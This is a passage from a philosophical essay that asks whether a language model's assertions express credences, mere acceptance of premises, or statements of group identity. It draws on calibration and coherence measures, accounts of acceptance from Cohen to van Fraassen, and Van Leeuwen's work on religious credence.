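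Hofweber and colleagues count answers such as "I am quite sure" and "I doubt it" as neither assent nor dissent, because a speaker's hedges *should* match her credence. If hedges helped define her credence, researchers could not use one to check the other.

This is a sensible reason, but leaving out hedges creates a serious problem. Keeling and Street consider almost the same ratio and reject it, because words like "perhaps" and "unsure" also stand for legitimate attitudes towards a proposition. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to "Unsure", 0.0099 to "Yes" and 0.0001 to "No". Under MAC, its credence that the bridge is safe is 0.99, which is enough for outright belief at the threshold used for the lottery, even though the model nearly always answers "Unsure". Including the hedges is also difficult. Keeling and Street see no clear way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of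 "probably", since the word and its probability are two different scales.

A further problem is that a model may give different probabilities after "Is it the case that the bridge is safe?" and "Is it true that the bridge is safe?", even though the two questions mean the same thing. MAC uses the first wording, but nothing about the bridge favors it. Hofweber and colleagues themselves restrict MAC to what they call *revealed belief*. If a model has learned to lie, the ratio measures its tendency to say "yes" rather than its confidence.

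### Whether there is a credence to measure

These problems would matter less if talk of a model's "confidence" were only a convenient way of describing its outputs. Keeling and Street's *semantic* claim is that scientists generally mean such talk literally. Many researchers who develop these measures say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, which makes sense only if models have uncertainty. By contrast, an engineer who only wants to filter out false answers needs a number that matches the model's success rate, whether or not it reflects a state of mind.

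The researchers whom Keeling and Street discuss hope that a model's credences will explain how it processes information. The credences would then have to be real internal states that help cause the model's behavior, as they are supposed to be in people. Economists, by contrast, often treat a credence as a number that an observer derives from someone's choices, without supposing that it corresponds to anything in her head. The researchers rarely use choices as evidence, although a study of latent beliefs could infer credences from what a model decides.

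Keeling and Street's *metaphysical* claim is that language models plausibly have degrees of belief, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Some models can move through a simulated environment with typed commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but statistical patterns in language might also be enough. Truth probes add some further support, since they show that a model's activations carry information about which statements are true. Keeling and Street reply that this information need not belong to a belief. If a model had desires whose strength happened to vary with whether statements were true, a probe could use those instead.

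A state could also track truth without coming in degrees. To establish that it does come in degrees, researchers would have to show that the model's activations change gradually as evidence about the bridge accumulates, and that its behavior changes with them. A probe's output is not enough, because many probes produce a number between 0 and 1 regardless of what they measure.

Keeling and Street's *epistemic* claim is that, even if models have credences, the ones that scientists attribute to them may generally be wrong. Agreement among the three measures would not settle this worry because, as Keeling and Street note, the measures are not independent. The network's output probabilities determine what it is likely to say, and so determine both the number it states and how often it says "yes". The stated number, the sample count and the token probability could therefore all come to about 0.8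 even if the model's credence were something else.

### Tests of coherence

A set of credences is *coherent* if it obeys the laws of probability. For example, a credence of 0.7 that the bridge is safe requires a credence of 0.3 that it is not. MAC measures these two credences with separate questions, so a model can break this rule. A model that tends to say "yes" might get 0.7 for "The bridge is safe" and 0.5 for "The bridge is not safe". Hofweber and colleagues consider this an advantage, because if the definition guaranteed coherence, nobody could test whether a model was coherent.

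They use an argument by James Joyce to explain why incoherence is a fault. The *Brier score* measures how far a set of credences is from the truth, so a lower score is better. It is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and 1 (if the proposition is true) or 0 (if it is false).

| Credences in "safe" and "not safe" | Score if the bridge is safe | Score if it is not safe |
|---|---|---|
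| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent pair does better whatever the condition of the bridge. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that does better whatever the facts are. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model ought to be coherent if its training gives it the aim of being truthful. This requirement doesn't apply to a model that only predicts text. After learning from inconsistent text, such a model could reasonably give more than 0.5 both to a statement and to its negation.

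In a 2024 study, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on partly synthetic text so that they could control how consistent the text was. The model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in its training data. When the researchers changed what the model had learned, it fell far short of what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would do with the new information.

Hofweber and colleagues take the first of these results as largely supporting the idea that norms of rationality have some effect on models. But it only weakly supports the credence reading, because a program with no attitudes, which merely recorded how often each statement appeared in its training text, would also become more coherent when the text did. The failure to update properly is more informative, because a credence in one proposition should affect credences in others. If a model learns that the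 bridge has collapsed but still gives a probability of 0.9 to trucks crossing it tomorrow, its probabilities are not related as credences should be. However, this result comes from changes to a specially trained model, and an assistant that reads a report of cracks during a conversation might update better.

### Why good calibration is not enough

Calibration compares numbers with the world instead of with each other. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the propositions to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. In general, for every value *x* that it uses:

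$$P(p \text{ is true} \mid c(p) = x) = x$$

Calibration is useful because if a calibrated model gives many bridges an 80% chance of being safe, about four in five of them will be. But a forecaster can be calibrated with very little information. Suppose 90% of the bridges in a county are safe, and a model answers "90%" whenever anyone asks about one of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it would give the same answer about a bridge with a visible crack, so a driver can't use the answer to judge whether her own bridge is more or less safe than the others.

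A more capable model could do better by imitation. Keeling and Street quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". An actor who has memorised an experienced engineer's estimates will say "80%" as often as she does and be right as often, but the confidence behind the number is hers. A model has many such people to imitate in its training text. It could also learn that questions about old bridges tend to go with lower numbers, and choose a figure on that basis without first judging how likely the particular bridge is to be safe.

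Engineers can also improve calibration from outside the model. If only 80% of the answers a model labels "95% confident" are correct, a simple program can change that label to "80% confident" before the user sees it. This corrects the stated confidence without making the model any less confident.

A number that a model states can express its own credence even if the number is badly calibrated, just as overconfident people have credences that are too high. The number would be the model's own if the state behind it also affected how the model hedges, what it infers and what it recommends. Researchers can test this by changing that state and checking whether the number and these behaviors change together, as in the test of use that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for belief.

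Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, argues that correct predictions do not by themselves establish belief, even when a model updates perfectly. Wu draws on David Hume, who held that believing something differs from supposing it in how a person thinks of it, not in the content. Someone can follow a chain of causes and effects within a supposition without believing any of it. For example, a statistics student can calculate that the chance of an imaginary bridge in her textbook being safe falls from 80% to 33% after a crack report. Her answer is correct, but she has no corresponding credence about a real bridge. The same reasoning applies to credence, because having a degree of belief also involves taking the world to be a certain way.

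### What the credence reading predicts

If a model's assertions express credences, evidence should move them by degrees. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.995 (odds of 199 to 1) that the bridge is safe, and then reads a crack report that is eight times as likely if the bridge is unsafe. The odds fall to about 25 to 1, or 96%. If the model's threshold for unqualified assertion is 0.99, it should switch from "The bridge is safe" to "The bridge is very probably safe". A model with only outright beliefs would have to keep the original sentence or withdraw it. The order of the evidence should not matter either. If a crack report and a favourable load test are independent signs of the bridge's condition, the model should end up with the same credence whichever it reads first. A user's insistence without evidence should change very little, so a model that reverses its answer in response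 is not reporting a stable credence.

Higher stakes may lead the model to change its advice or add a hedge, but they should not change the probability it states. If that probability drops from 95% to 70% only because children are on board, it reflects caution as well as confidence, and a driver who then allows for the children herself will adjust for them twice.

A change of task can alter the number without any change of mind. Suppose the delivery planner has a credence of 0.8 that the bridge passed its inspection. It also thinks that the bridge has a 95% chance of being safe if it passed and a 20% chance if it did not. Its overall credence that the bridge is safe is then:

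$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.20 \times 0.2 = 0.80$$

The planner should say 95% when told to assume that the bridge passed, and 80% when asked a sincere question outside the task. Both answers come from the same set of credences, so this reading can explain the planner's behavior without a separate attitude of acceptance, at least when it reports a probability. The loyal resident is harder to explain. If the model says "99%" in the resident's voice and "80%" in its own, and the role supplies no new information or assumption about the bridge, no single set of coherent credences produces both numbers. Either the resident and the Assistant have different credences, or at least one of the numbers is only part of the performance.

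## The view that models accept what they say without believing it

A defence lawyer can spend a whole trial reasoning from the claim that her client is innocent, although the evidence has convinced her that he is guilty. She calls witnesses who support his alibi, looks for gaps in the prosecution's story and tells the jury that he is innocent. Belief or high credence in his innocence can't explain what she does, because she has neither. Philosophers call her attitude *acceptance*. On the acceptance reading, a model that says "The bridge is safe" resembles her. It uses the sentence as a premise because its instructions, role or training supply it, whether or not anything in the model amounts to a belief about the bridge.

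### Four accounts of acceptance

Cohen (1992), in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, treats belief as involuntary and acceptance as voluntary. On his account, a lawyer believes that her client is guilty if, when she considers the question, she normally feels it true that he did it and false that he did not. She cannot decide to stop feeling this. Cohen defines acceptance as a "policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" a claim as a premise in some or all contexts (quoted in Soter, *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*). The lawyer can adopt such a policy whenever she has reason to.

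Cohen also holds that belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, whereas a person either accepts a premise or does not. Someone who accepts several premises also accepts whatever she sees follows from them. Suppose the client is innocent only if six independent claims about the evening are all true, and the lawyer has a credence of 0.8 in each. Her credence that all six are true is $0.8^6$, or about 26%, so she can think each claim is likely and still think he is guilty. But in her closing speech she accepts all six and concludes from them, without hedging, that he is innocent.

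Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another where it is just as relevant. The lawyer accepts her client's innocence in the courtroom but not, as Soter puts it, at brunch with her friends. Belief does not vary in this way, since it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun. Bratman also denies that acceptance is mere supposition or pretence. The lawyer decides whom to call as a witness on the basis that her client is innocent, which is more than exploring what would follow if that were true.

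Suppose a second lawyer works on the case and is convinced that the client is innocent. Cohen would say she accepts his innocence too, because she uses it as a premise. Soter, however, reads Bratman as holding that beliefs form the default background of deliberation and that acceptance adjusts that background. On this reading, only the first lawyer's reasoning requires acceptance as well as belief to explain it.

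Robert Stalnaker uses the word more broadly than either. In *Common Ground* (2002), he says that to accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, ignoring at least for a while the possibility that it is false. Belief is the most basic kind of acceptance, because the simplest reason to treat something as true is that one believes it. Other kinds include presuming innocence for the sake of fairness and granting a point for the sake of argument. In this sense, both lawyers accept that the client is innocent, and "the model accepts that the bridge is safe" leaves open whether the model also believes it.

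Bas van Fraassen developed his account for scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes his view that accepting a theory "involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate", meaning that its claims about observable things are true. A physicist could accept a theory of subatomic particles, believe that it gets every observable result right, and remain agnostic about whether the particles exist. In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (van Fraassen, 2001), acceptance also commits the physicist to viewing nature in the theory's terms, which includes using it to design experiments and requiring new theories to be compatible with it. A lawyer would come close to this if she believed that the story of her client's innocence fitted everything the witnesses had seen, built her whole case on it, and had no opinion about whether it was true.

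| Account | Is it a matter of choice? | Can it be limited to the courtroom? | Can reasons other than evidence support it? | What has to fit together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Yes | Yes, but it can also cover every context | Yes | The premises and whatever the lawyer sees to follow from them |
| Bratman | Yes | Yes, it is relative to a context | Yes, practical pressures | Her premises within a context, though they may differ in the next |
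| Stalnaker | Not always, since belief counts as acceptance | Yes | Yes, such as fairness | Her premises within a conversation, by the same logic as beliefs |
| Van Fraassen | Partly, but so is belief | An accepted theory is a general guide to research and practice | Yes, such as simplicity | Her commitment and her opinion of how reliable the theory is |

Van Fraassen's last requirement is strict because he holds that nobody can be committed to using a theory as a practical guide while actively disbelieving that it is reliable. The lawyer can rely on a story she thinks is false because it serves her aim of giving her client a proper defence, but she could not rely on it in the same way to decide whether to lend him her car.

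The philosopher Paul Teller doubts that acceptance and belief are different attitudes. If someone acts on a theory, defends it and thinks in its terms all her life, her remark that she does not believe it can sound like lip service. Van Fraassen replies that a theory can be right about everything observable without being true, and that anyone who sees this can believe the theory is right about everything observable without believing it is true. This shows that the two attitudes differ in content, but it gives an observer no way to tell which one a person has.

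Soter distinguishes acceptance from belief by how the mind produces the behavior. On what she calls the *gating view*, the lawyer's belief in her client's guilt persists throughout the trial. The lawyer has to notice where it would influence her, block that influence, and redirect her reasoning towards his innocence. Soter compares this to controlling the effects of an emotion. It takes continual effort, so a tired or distracted lawyer may fail to do it. Someone who accepted a claim perfectly could reason and act exactly like someone who believed it, but she would have to do deliberately what the believer does by default.

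### Asserting what one merely accepts

Cohen asks whether we should presume that people's statements express what they believe or what they accept. The lawyer's "My client is innocent" may be too easy a case for acceptance, because every juror knows what her job requires and few would take her words as a report of her beliefs. Researchers are a better test, because they assert their theories in print and at conferences, often without any sign that they are playing a role.

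In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher (2018) calls the attitude behind such claims *endorsement*, the committed advocacy of a theory during research. Endorsement can be reasonable even when disagreement among experts makes belief unreasonable. One reason for it is that a field does better if its members do not all pursue the same idea. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for the cause of a disease. Theory A has a probability of 0.6, its only rival, B, has a probability of 0.4, and any five laboratories could confirm the true theory by working on it. If all ten pursue A because it is more likely, they have a 60% chance of finding the cause. If five pursue each theory, they are certain to find it, though five of them will be advocating a theory they consider probably false. In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher (2021) uses endorsement to explain why researchers can properly assert theories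 they have good reason to doubt.

Philosophers face the same problem with their own views. Barnett (2019), in *Philosophy Without Belief*, starts from the argument that philosophers should not believe a controversial view if equally able colleagues reject it. If they accept this argument and still defend the view, they seem insincere. Barnett answers that they can hold the view sincerely if they reach it by reasoning that sets the disagreement aside. Plakias (2019), in *Publishing Without Belief*, argues that there is nothing wrong with publishing philosophical work one does not believe.

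These cases go further than the selfless assertions of a teacher like Stella, who tells her class what the evidence supports. A researcher who endorses theory B asserts something she herself thinks the evidence is against. Her statement is still an assertion, as Stella's is, because she has to defend it or retract it if challenged.

But her readers can examine her arguments and know how research works. Assertions that express acceptance mislead people who lack this background. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, gives the example of an AI expert who accepts that a chatbot is conscious, perhaps as a precaution against mistreating it, and says that it is. If she does not explain that her assertion expresses acceptance, her audience may think the claim is well supported. Similarly, a driver who cannot see a delivery planner's instructions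 may think its claim that the bridge passed its inspection is well supported.

### Premises that a model receives

A model's instructions can give it a premise to work from, as a brief does for a lawyer, but the model might repeat the premise without accepting it. Peters, writing about what people mean when they call chatbots conscious, distinguishes a commitment to *expressing* a claim from a commitment to *using* it in inference and decision. For example, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika advertises an "empathetic friend" but notes on another page that Replika is not sentient. Peters calls this strategic pretence, because the company advertises the claim without treating it as true in its own thinking.

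The delivery planner has been told to assume that the bridge passed its inspection. If it repeats this in every summary but sends the trucks through the tunnel, with no other reason to prefer the tunnel, it is at most committed to expressing the premise. If it routes the trucks over the bridge, calculates the time saved and infers that it can cancel the tunnel permits, it is using the premise the way the lawyer uses the premise that her client is innocent.

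An assigned persona is harder to classify. A model that writes lines for a loyal resident in a play resembles an actor more than a lawyer. Peters would call the nearest human attitude *imaginative affirmation*, in which a person treats a claim as true when imagining but not when planning. The model accepts the resident's claim as a premise once the claim guides what the model does for the user, for example when the user asks the resident for directions to the hospital and the model plans a route over the bridge. On make-believe accounts of chatbots, the user does the imagining, so the distinction between imagining and accepting does not apply to the model.

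The acceptance reading is more useful for particular premises that a model adopts and can later drop than for the model's default voice. The most ambitious version covers the default voice too, since Cohen allows a policy of acceptance to apply in all contexts. On this version, post-training might give a model a general policy of reasoning from whatever a knowledgeable assistant would take as given, and its ordinary answer to the driver would express that policy. But a knowledgeable assistant follows the evidence, and the policy would never lapse. The model would therefore withdraw "The bridge is safe" after a credible crack report and give the same answer in every setting, exactly as a believer would. On Cohen's account, the only remaining difference would be that a believer *feels* the bridge to be safe. If models have no feelings, they have no beliefs in his sense, and all their reasoned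 assertions express acceptance at most. That conclusion follows from his definition of belief and would hold whatever experiments on models found.

### Defining acceptance by behavior

Ward and colleagues (2023) set out to define deception by AI systems in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. For this they needed a way to attribute attitudes from behavior alone, without assumptions about a system's mental states. Roughly, they treat an agent as accepting a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true. Write $D$ for the decision the agent actually makes, $D_p$ for the decision it would make if it observed that *p* was true, and $D_{\neg p}$ for the one it would make if it observed that *p* was false. The agent accepts *p* when:

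$$D = D_p \quad \text{and} \quad D_p \neq D_{\neg p}$$

The second condition excludes propositions that make no difference to the decision. In the lawyer's case, the decision is whether to let her client testify that he was at home. Her profession forbids her to present testimony she knows to be false. She would call him if she had seen him at home, but not if she had seen him commit the crime. She does call him, so under the definition she accepts that he is innocent. The second lawyer, who believes that he is innocent, also calls him and would make the same choices in the other two situations. The definition therefore gives the same result for both, although in Cohen's sense only the second lawyer believes what she accepts.

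This definition also fails to separate acceptance from credence. A driver with a credence of 0.8 that the bridge is safe will cross it in a van if the possible loss is small enough. She would do the same if she had observed that the bridge was safe, so she counts as accepting that it is. When a school bus is following her, she takes the detour, as she would if she had observed that the bridge was unsafe. She now counts as accepting that it is unsafe, although she still thinks it is probably safe.

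A delivery planner that follows its instructions exactly raises a different problem. If it would keep routing trucks over the bridge even after observing that the bridge had failed its inspection, then $D_p$ and $D_{\neg p}$ are the same, and the definition does not count it as accepting that the bridge passed. But acceptance differs from belief partly in that one can keep accepting a premise despite contrary evidence. The definition requires decisions to respond to observation, so it fits belief better than this kind of acceptance.

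Researchers could improve the test by repeating it in different contexts. A planner that acts on the premise during the task, and stops when the task ends, accepts it in Bratman's sense without believing it. Repetition would not detect acceptance in Cohen's sense if the policy covers every context. The difference between acceptance and belief also affects who counts as deceptive, because Ward and colleagues require that a deceiver not believe the falsehood she leads someone else to believe. If acting on a claim is enough for believing it, the lawyer who persuades a jury of her client's innocence does not deceive them, and neither does a planner that convinces a driver of the premise it assumes.

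### Whether acceptance requires a choice

Cohen and Bratman hold that people choose what they accept, and Soter describes the choice as a conscious mental act. The lawyer could have declined the case, whereas a model receives its premise as text and its training makes it likely to comply. When someone sets a calculator to degrees, we do not say that the calculator has accepted that its angles are in degrees. If acceptance requires a choice and models make none, they do not accept anything.

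An account of acceptance that does not depend on choice would avoid this objection. Stalnaker counts belief as a form of acceptance, so he cannot require all acceptance to be voluntary. Van Fraassen thinks people have some choice in how far their beliefs go beyond their evidence, so choice cannot be what separates belief from acceptance. He says the two differ in what the attitude is, not in why a person has it. But acceptance in van Fraassen's sense includes a belief, and acceptance in Stalnaker's sense is compatible with believing the same proposition, so neither account gives much support to the claim that models accept what they say without believing it.

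The lawyer's choice explains why professional reasons can start and end her reliance on her client's innocence, while further evidence of his guilt need not end it. A better reply is that a model's reliance on a premise could follow the same pattern even though someone else supplied the premise. A junior lawyer whose firm assigns her the case also accepts that her client is innocent, though she may have had no say.

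The junior lawyer could still have objected, and she understands what she has been asked to do. The comparison with a model would therefore be stronger if the model were selective. Suppose that it agrees to assume an uninspected bridge is safe when the assumption is for a classroom exercise, but refuses when a real school bus has to cross, and that it is responding to the purpose of the request rather than to a fixed phrase in it. It would then be sensitive to practical reasons, unlike a calculator. Whether this amounts to choosing depends on what else choice requires. If choice requires consciousness, as Soter's description suggests, the objection still applies to acceptance in Cohen's and Bratman's full sense, but the model's behavior would have the pattern that makes the concept of acceptance useful for prediction.

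### Whether acceptance requires beliefs

To defend her client on the assumption that he is innocent, the lawyer has to know that she is in court, that the trial is still going on and what her job is. If she merely accepted these things too, something else would have to guide her to accept them now and not at other times. At some point she needs beliefs about where she is and what she is trying to do.

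The original accounts all leave room for such beliefs, and some depend on them. Bratman holds that acceptance adjusts a background of beliefs, and van Fraassen holds that accepting a theory includes believing that it is empirically adequate. In Stalnaker's account of conversation, a proposition is common ground only if the participants accept it, *believe* that everyone accepts it, believe that everyone believes this, and so on. He describes two party guests, Alice and Bob, who might refer to someone as "the man drinking a martini" although both know that his glass contains Perrier. They understand each other because each has a true belief about what the other is taking for granted. Stalnaker adds that even a liar has to believe that her hearers will have the information they need to interpret her lies.

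This is a serious problem for the claim that models accept everything and believe nothing. A defender could concede that models have a few beliefs about the conversation, such as that the instructions call for a certain assumption and that the user wants a route. The position would then resemble Frankish's view that chatbots have beliefs only about their game. But this concession is hard to limit, because a planner that can believe that its instructions mention a bridge, or that an inspection certificate in the same conversation reads "failed", seems able to have beliefs about the bridge too.

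Alternatively, a defender could deny that the states that keep track of the context are beliefs. A calculator in degree mode uses the right formula without believing that it is in degree mode, and an instruction might switch a network's premises in the same mechanical way. This is plausible when a fixed phrase marks the beginning and end of a task, but less so when a driver interrupts a planning session to say, "My daughter is on that bus. Can it really cross?" To answer her properly, the system has to work out that her question is not part of the exercise. A state that registers this, guides the answer, and changes back when she says she wants to return to the plan has much of the functional role of a belief.

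So the objection defeats the general claim, but a model could still accept a particular premise without believing it. The model would not need an opinion about the bridge to do this. On Soter's account, people can gate uncertainty as well as confident belief, as when a parent who does not know whether his child is lying decides to take the child's word.

### What the acceptance reading predicts

If the planner merely accepts that the bridge passed its inspection, a crack report should change its answer to a sincere question about the bridge but should not, by itself, change the premise of the plan. The report may still show that a plan built on the premise would be useless, and then the planner should ask whether to drop the premise instead of quietly replacing it with the opposite one. The planner should also keep using the premise at full strength until it drops it entirely, whereas a credence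 would fall a little with each new report.

The same contrast appears when a plan depends on several premises. Suppose a route crosses six bridges, and the planner is told to assume that all six passed inspection. If it has a credence of 0.8 that each bridge passed, and treats the results as independent, it should still schedule the trucks as though the whole route were open. If asked outside the task how likely it is that all six passed, it should answer about 26%.

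Practical reasons support acceptance, so higher stakes can end it without new evidence. A planner may assume a bridge is sound when routing a van full of parcels but not when routing a school bus. Its estimate of the bridge's condition should be the same in both cases.

When the task or role ends, the premise should lapse, just as the lawyer stops assuming her client's innocence at brunch. If the planner still tells the next driver that the bridge passed, and nothing in their conversation supports this, it is no longer just accepting a premise for the task. Soter's account suggests another sign that could appear while the task is still running. A tired lawyer may let slip a remark that makes sense only if her client is guilty. Similarly, a planner might treat the bridge as sound but reserve a spare crew near the tunnel without being told to allow for closures. This would suggest that the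 model also represents the bridge as doubtful and has not fully kept that out of its plan.

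## The view that some statements mark group identity

On the group-identity reading, some of a language model's statements work like the statements people make to show that they belong to a group. Suppose a resident has campaigned for years to keep a local bridge open. Her statement that the bridge is safe can show her neighbours that she belongs, whether or not she would drive her own children across it. If she tells them that it may be unsafe, they will doubt her loyalty. She is therefore less free to drop the claim than a lawyer, who can stop assuming her client's innocence when the trial ends without anyone thinking less of her. The best-developed theory of such statements in people is about religion.

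### Two attitudes and two maps

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that the word "belief" covers two attitudes, factual belief and religious credence, much as "jade" turned out to cover two minerals. Most people have factual belief that dogs have noses, while many Christians have religious credence that Christ is alive. The two attitudes differ in how people treat a claim, so in principle either can have any content.

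Van Leeuwen's 2023 book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, gives factual belief four marks that religious credence lacks. Eric Schwitzgebel explains them with these examples in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews:

| Mark | Factual belief that there is beer in the fridge | Religious credence that God is a Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | Anyone who looks and sees beer cannot help believing it | The holder in some sense chooses it |
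| Vulnerable to evidence | A look at an empty fridge ends it | Scientific findings normally leave it in place |
| Active in all settings | It guides action whenever beer is relevant | It has little influence outside religious settings |
| Background to other attitudes | Someone who imagines a beer-loving guest opening the fridge imagines him noticing the beer | The holder does not revise her understanding of logic to fit it |

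According to Van Leeuwen, religious credences also have three distinctive features. First, people who hold them take them to show how one ought to live. Second, people elaborate on them freely, as religious specialists among the Kwaio do when they improvise new details about their ancestors. Someone who knows that her cupboard contains almonds doesn't similarly invent cashews. Third, religious credences depend heavily on special authorities. In a study of people who left cults, a conflict of values, such as the discovery that a guru had behaved immorally, set off the last stage of doubt in 71% of cases.

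Someone with a religious credence keeps her factual beliefs as well. In *The Factual Belief Fallacy*, Van Leeuwen describes this as having two maps. A child who pretends a couch is a spaceship uses one map to steer the spaceship and another to avoid bumping into the couch. When the game ends, she drops the first map, but the second still shows a couch. Similarly, one map may show a communicant the flesh of Jesus where the other shows a wafer. Van Leeuwen thinks the religious map guides people in sacred settings and when something tests their religious identity, but often goes unused at other times, even when it is relevant to what they are doing.

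As one example, Van Leeuwen's *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation* quotes Erik Duhaime on his experiment with Muslim shopkeepers in Marrakech. The shopkeepers could take 20 dirhams for themselves, take 10 and send 30 to charity, or take nothing and send 60 to charity. Everyone who chose while the call to prayer was audible sent the 60, but fewer than half of those who chose in the 20 minutes after it did. A factual belief that God is always watching should have affected the choice at any time of day.

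Van Leeuwen holds that religious credences serve to support group identity. People show that they belong by performing rituals and professing doctrines, and a doctrine shows membership better if the evidence does not compel everyone to accept it. Suppose a quarter of the people in a town belong to the residents' group. If 95% of members and 90% of non-members would say that the bridge has two lanes, hearing someone say so raises the probability that she is a member only from 25% to 26%. If 90% of members but only 5% of non-members would say that the bridge can never fall, hearing her say that raises the probability from 25% to 86%.

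The claim in this calculation need not be religious. Van Leeuwen (2026) writes in *The wide angle*, "Anything can be sacralized". However, he does not think every religious statement expresses a religious credence, and he accepts that some people factually believe their doctrines.

### How people talk about the two attitudes

If there are two attitudes, people may use different words for them when they talk about each other. In *To Believe Is Not to Think*, Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann tested this in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, using "think" and "believe" or their nearest local counterparts. In the first study, 344 people completed 25 sentences by choosing one of the two verbs. Ten sentences were religious ("Jesus Christ died for human sins") and 15 were matter-of-fact ("Brazil is in South America"). In the second study, another 388 people completed the same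 sentences in their own words.

The third study, with 328 people, kept the final sentence fixed and changed the story before it. Kerry refuses aspirin for her headaches because her medical school teaches that drinking water is the cure. Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer is the cure. Participants then chose whether to say that each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure. The table gives regression coefficients, where a larger number means a stronger preference for "believe" in the religious case.

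| Study | United States | Ghana | Thailand | China | Vanuatu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of verb | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Free response | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Matched stories | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one for the matched stories in Ghana. The Ghanaian participants lived in a rural area, and Ghanaian students in a small follow-up did seem to show the difference. Van Leeuwen and colleagues say that the exception may be an accident of the experiment. They also suggest that many people in Ghana may hold religious ideas in a matter-of-fact way because talk of the supernatural is so common there.

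The studies rule out some simpler explanations. Participants did not use "believe" more for obscure facts than for famous ones, as they should have if the word only meant that the person was unsure. In Ghana and Vanuatu, they used it more for their own religions than for other people's, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it expressed the participant's own disagreement.

The results show that people in very different places notice something about religious belief, but they don't show that it is a second attitude. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that people choose the verb according to what the attitude is about. The matched stories weaken this argument, because both end with the same claim about aspirin. But the stories still differ in why the woman rejects aspirin, and people may use "believes" to signal that her reason is a church's teaching. The verbs are an even poorer guide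 to a language model's attitudes. A model learned them from people who use them this way, so it could write "I think the bridge is safe" and "I believe in honesty" without having two different attitudes, or any attitude at all.

### Paying partisans to be accurate

Political surveys offer a more direct test, because researchers can give people a reason to put accuracy before loyalty. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether inflation rose under a particular president. Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered some participants small payments for correct answers. This reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by about four fifths.

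Much of the original gap therefore came from people expressing support for their party. Partisans who give the correct answer when paid for it already knew it or could work it out. The effect of paying for "don't know" answers suggests that many others had no real opinion and gave an answer that favored their side. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna 2015) found that partisan differences over the state of the economy also shrank when the survey simply asked people to be accurate.

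The part of the gap that remains when people are paid for correct answers may reflect sincere belief. Payment can also mislead researchers, because a partisan who thinks the researchers are biased can earn money by giving the answer he expects them to mark as correct. Still, the experiments separate what people say from what they would say if accuracy mattered more to them, and the theory of two maps depends on that difference.

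### Whether one attitude could explain the pattern

Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne object that ordinary factual beliefs are often as vague and changeable as religious ones. People say that the country is in recession, or that quantum mechanics is true, with little idea of what this means, and they leave the details to experts as Catholics leave the Trinity to theologians. Van Leeuwen replies that these are not factual beliefs in his sense. Someone who is unsure what a recession is can still know that she hasn't had a raise in four years. He thinks his critics overlook factual beliefs like this one because they are so obvious.

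Under this reply, a belief that resists evidence or depends on context does not count as factual, so no example could show that factual beliefs do these things. The theory can then be tested only on whether the marks go together, that is, whether a claim that survives contrary evidence also tends to guide action only in certain settings. Van Leeuwen does say that they go together. He calls the two attitudes "attractor positions", meaning that real attitudes tend to cluster around them, though some lie in between.

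Levy, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, denies that religious beliefs are especially dependent on context. He surveys evidence that beliefs about ordinary matters also guide people in some contexts but not others, while supernatural beliefs often guide people far outside religious settings. He explains the variation by fluency, the ease with which the mind handles an idea. According to a post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2017), fluency depends partly on how hard a proposition is to imagine, how central it is to a person's other beliefs and how closely it is tied to her view of herself. On this account, features of particular propositions explain what Van Leeuwen attributes to a special attitude. A physicist knows that a falling object covers a distance of $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, and can calculate that a ball dropped from a 20-metre bridge lands after about two seconds. She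 does not use the formula when she runs to catch a ball, because the calculation takes too long, but this does not show that she never believed it.

Van Leeuwen accepts that difficult doctrines may work like this. But "God is watching" is an easy thought on any day of the week, and it is hard to see why it would become difficult minutes after a call to prayer. Difficult ideas also tend to make people think more analytically, whereas mentioning God readily prompts religious thought.

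This is a good argument against fluency, but it leaves another explanation that needs only one attitude: ordinary beliefs also have more effect when something brings them to mind, as when a road sign slows a driver who already knew the speed limit. Van Leeuwen could point to how precisely people start and stop. He cites Cheryl Townsend Gilkes, who described services in Black American churches where worshippers seemed to lose control of their bodies to the Holy Spirit, yet always recovered before the final hymn. To stop on time, they must have kept track of where they were, so their factual map stayed in use. But people who sincerely believed in the Spirit could also learn when a service ends, so the timing does not show which attitude the worshippers had towards it.

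Konrad Szocik also thinks the difference lies in content. He argues that religious communities treat religious claims as facts. The Ghanaian result fits this suggestion, though it is only one result from one site.

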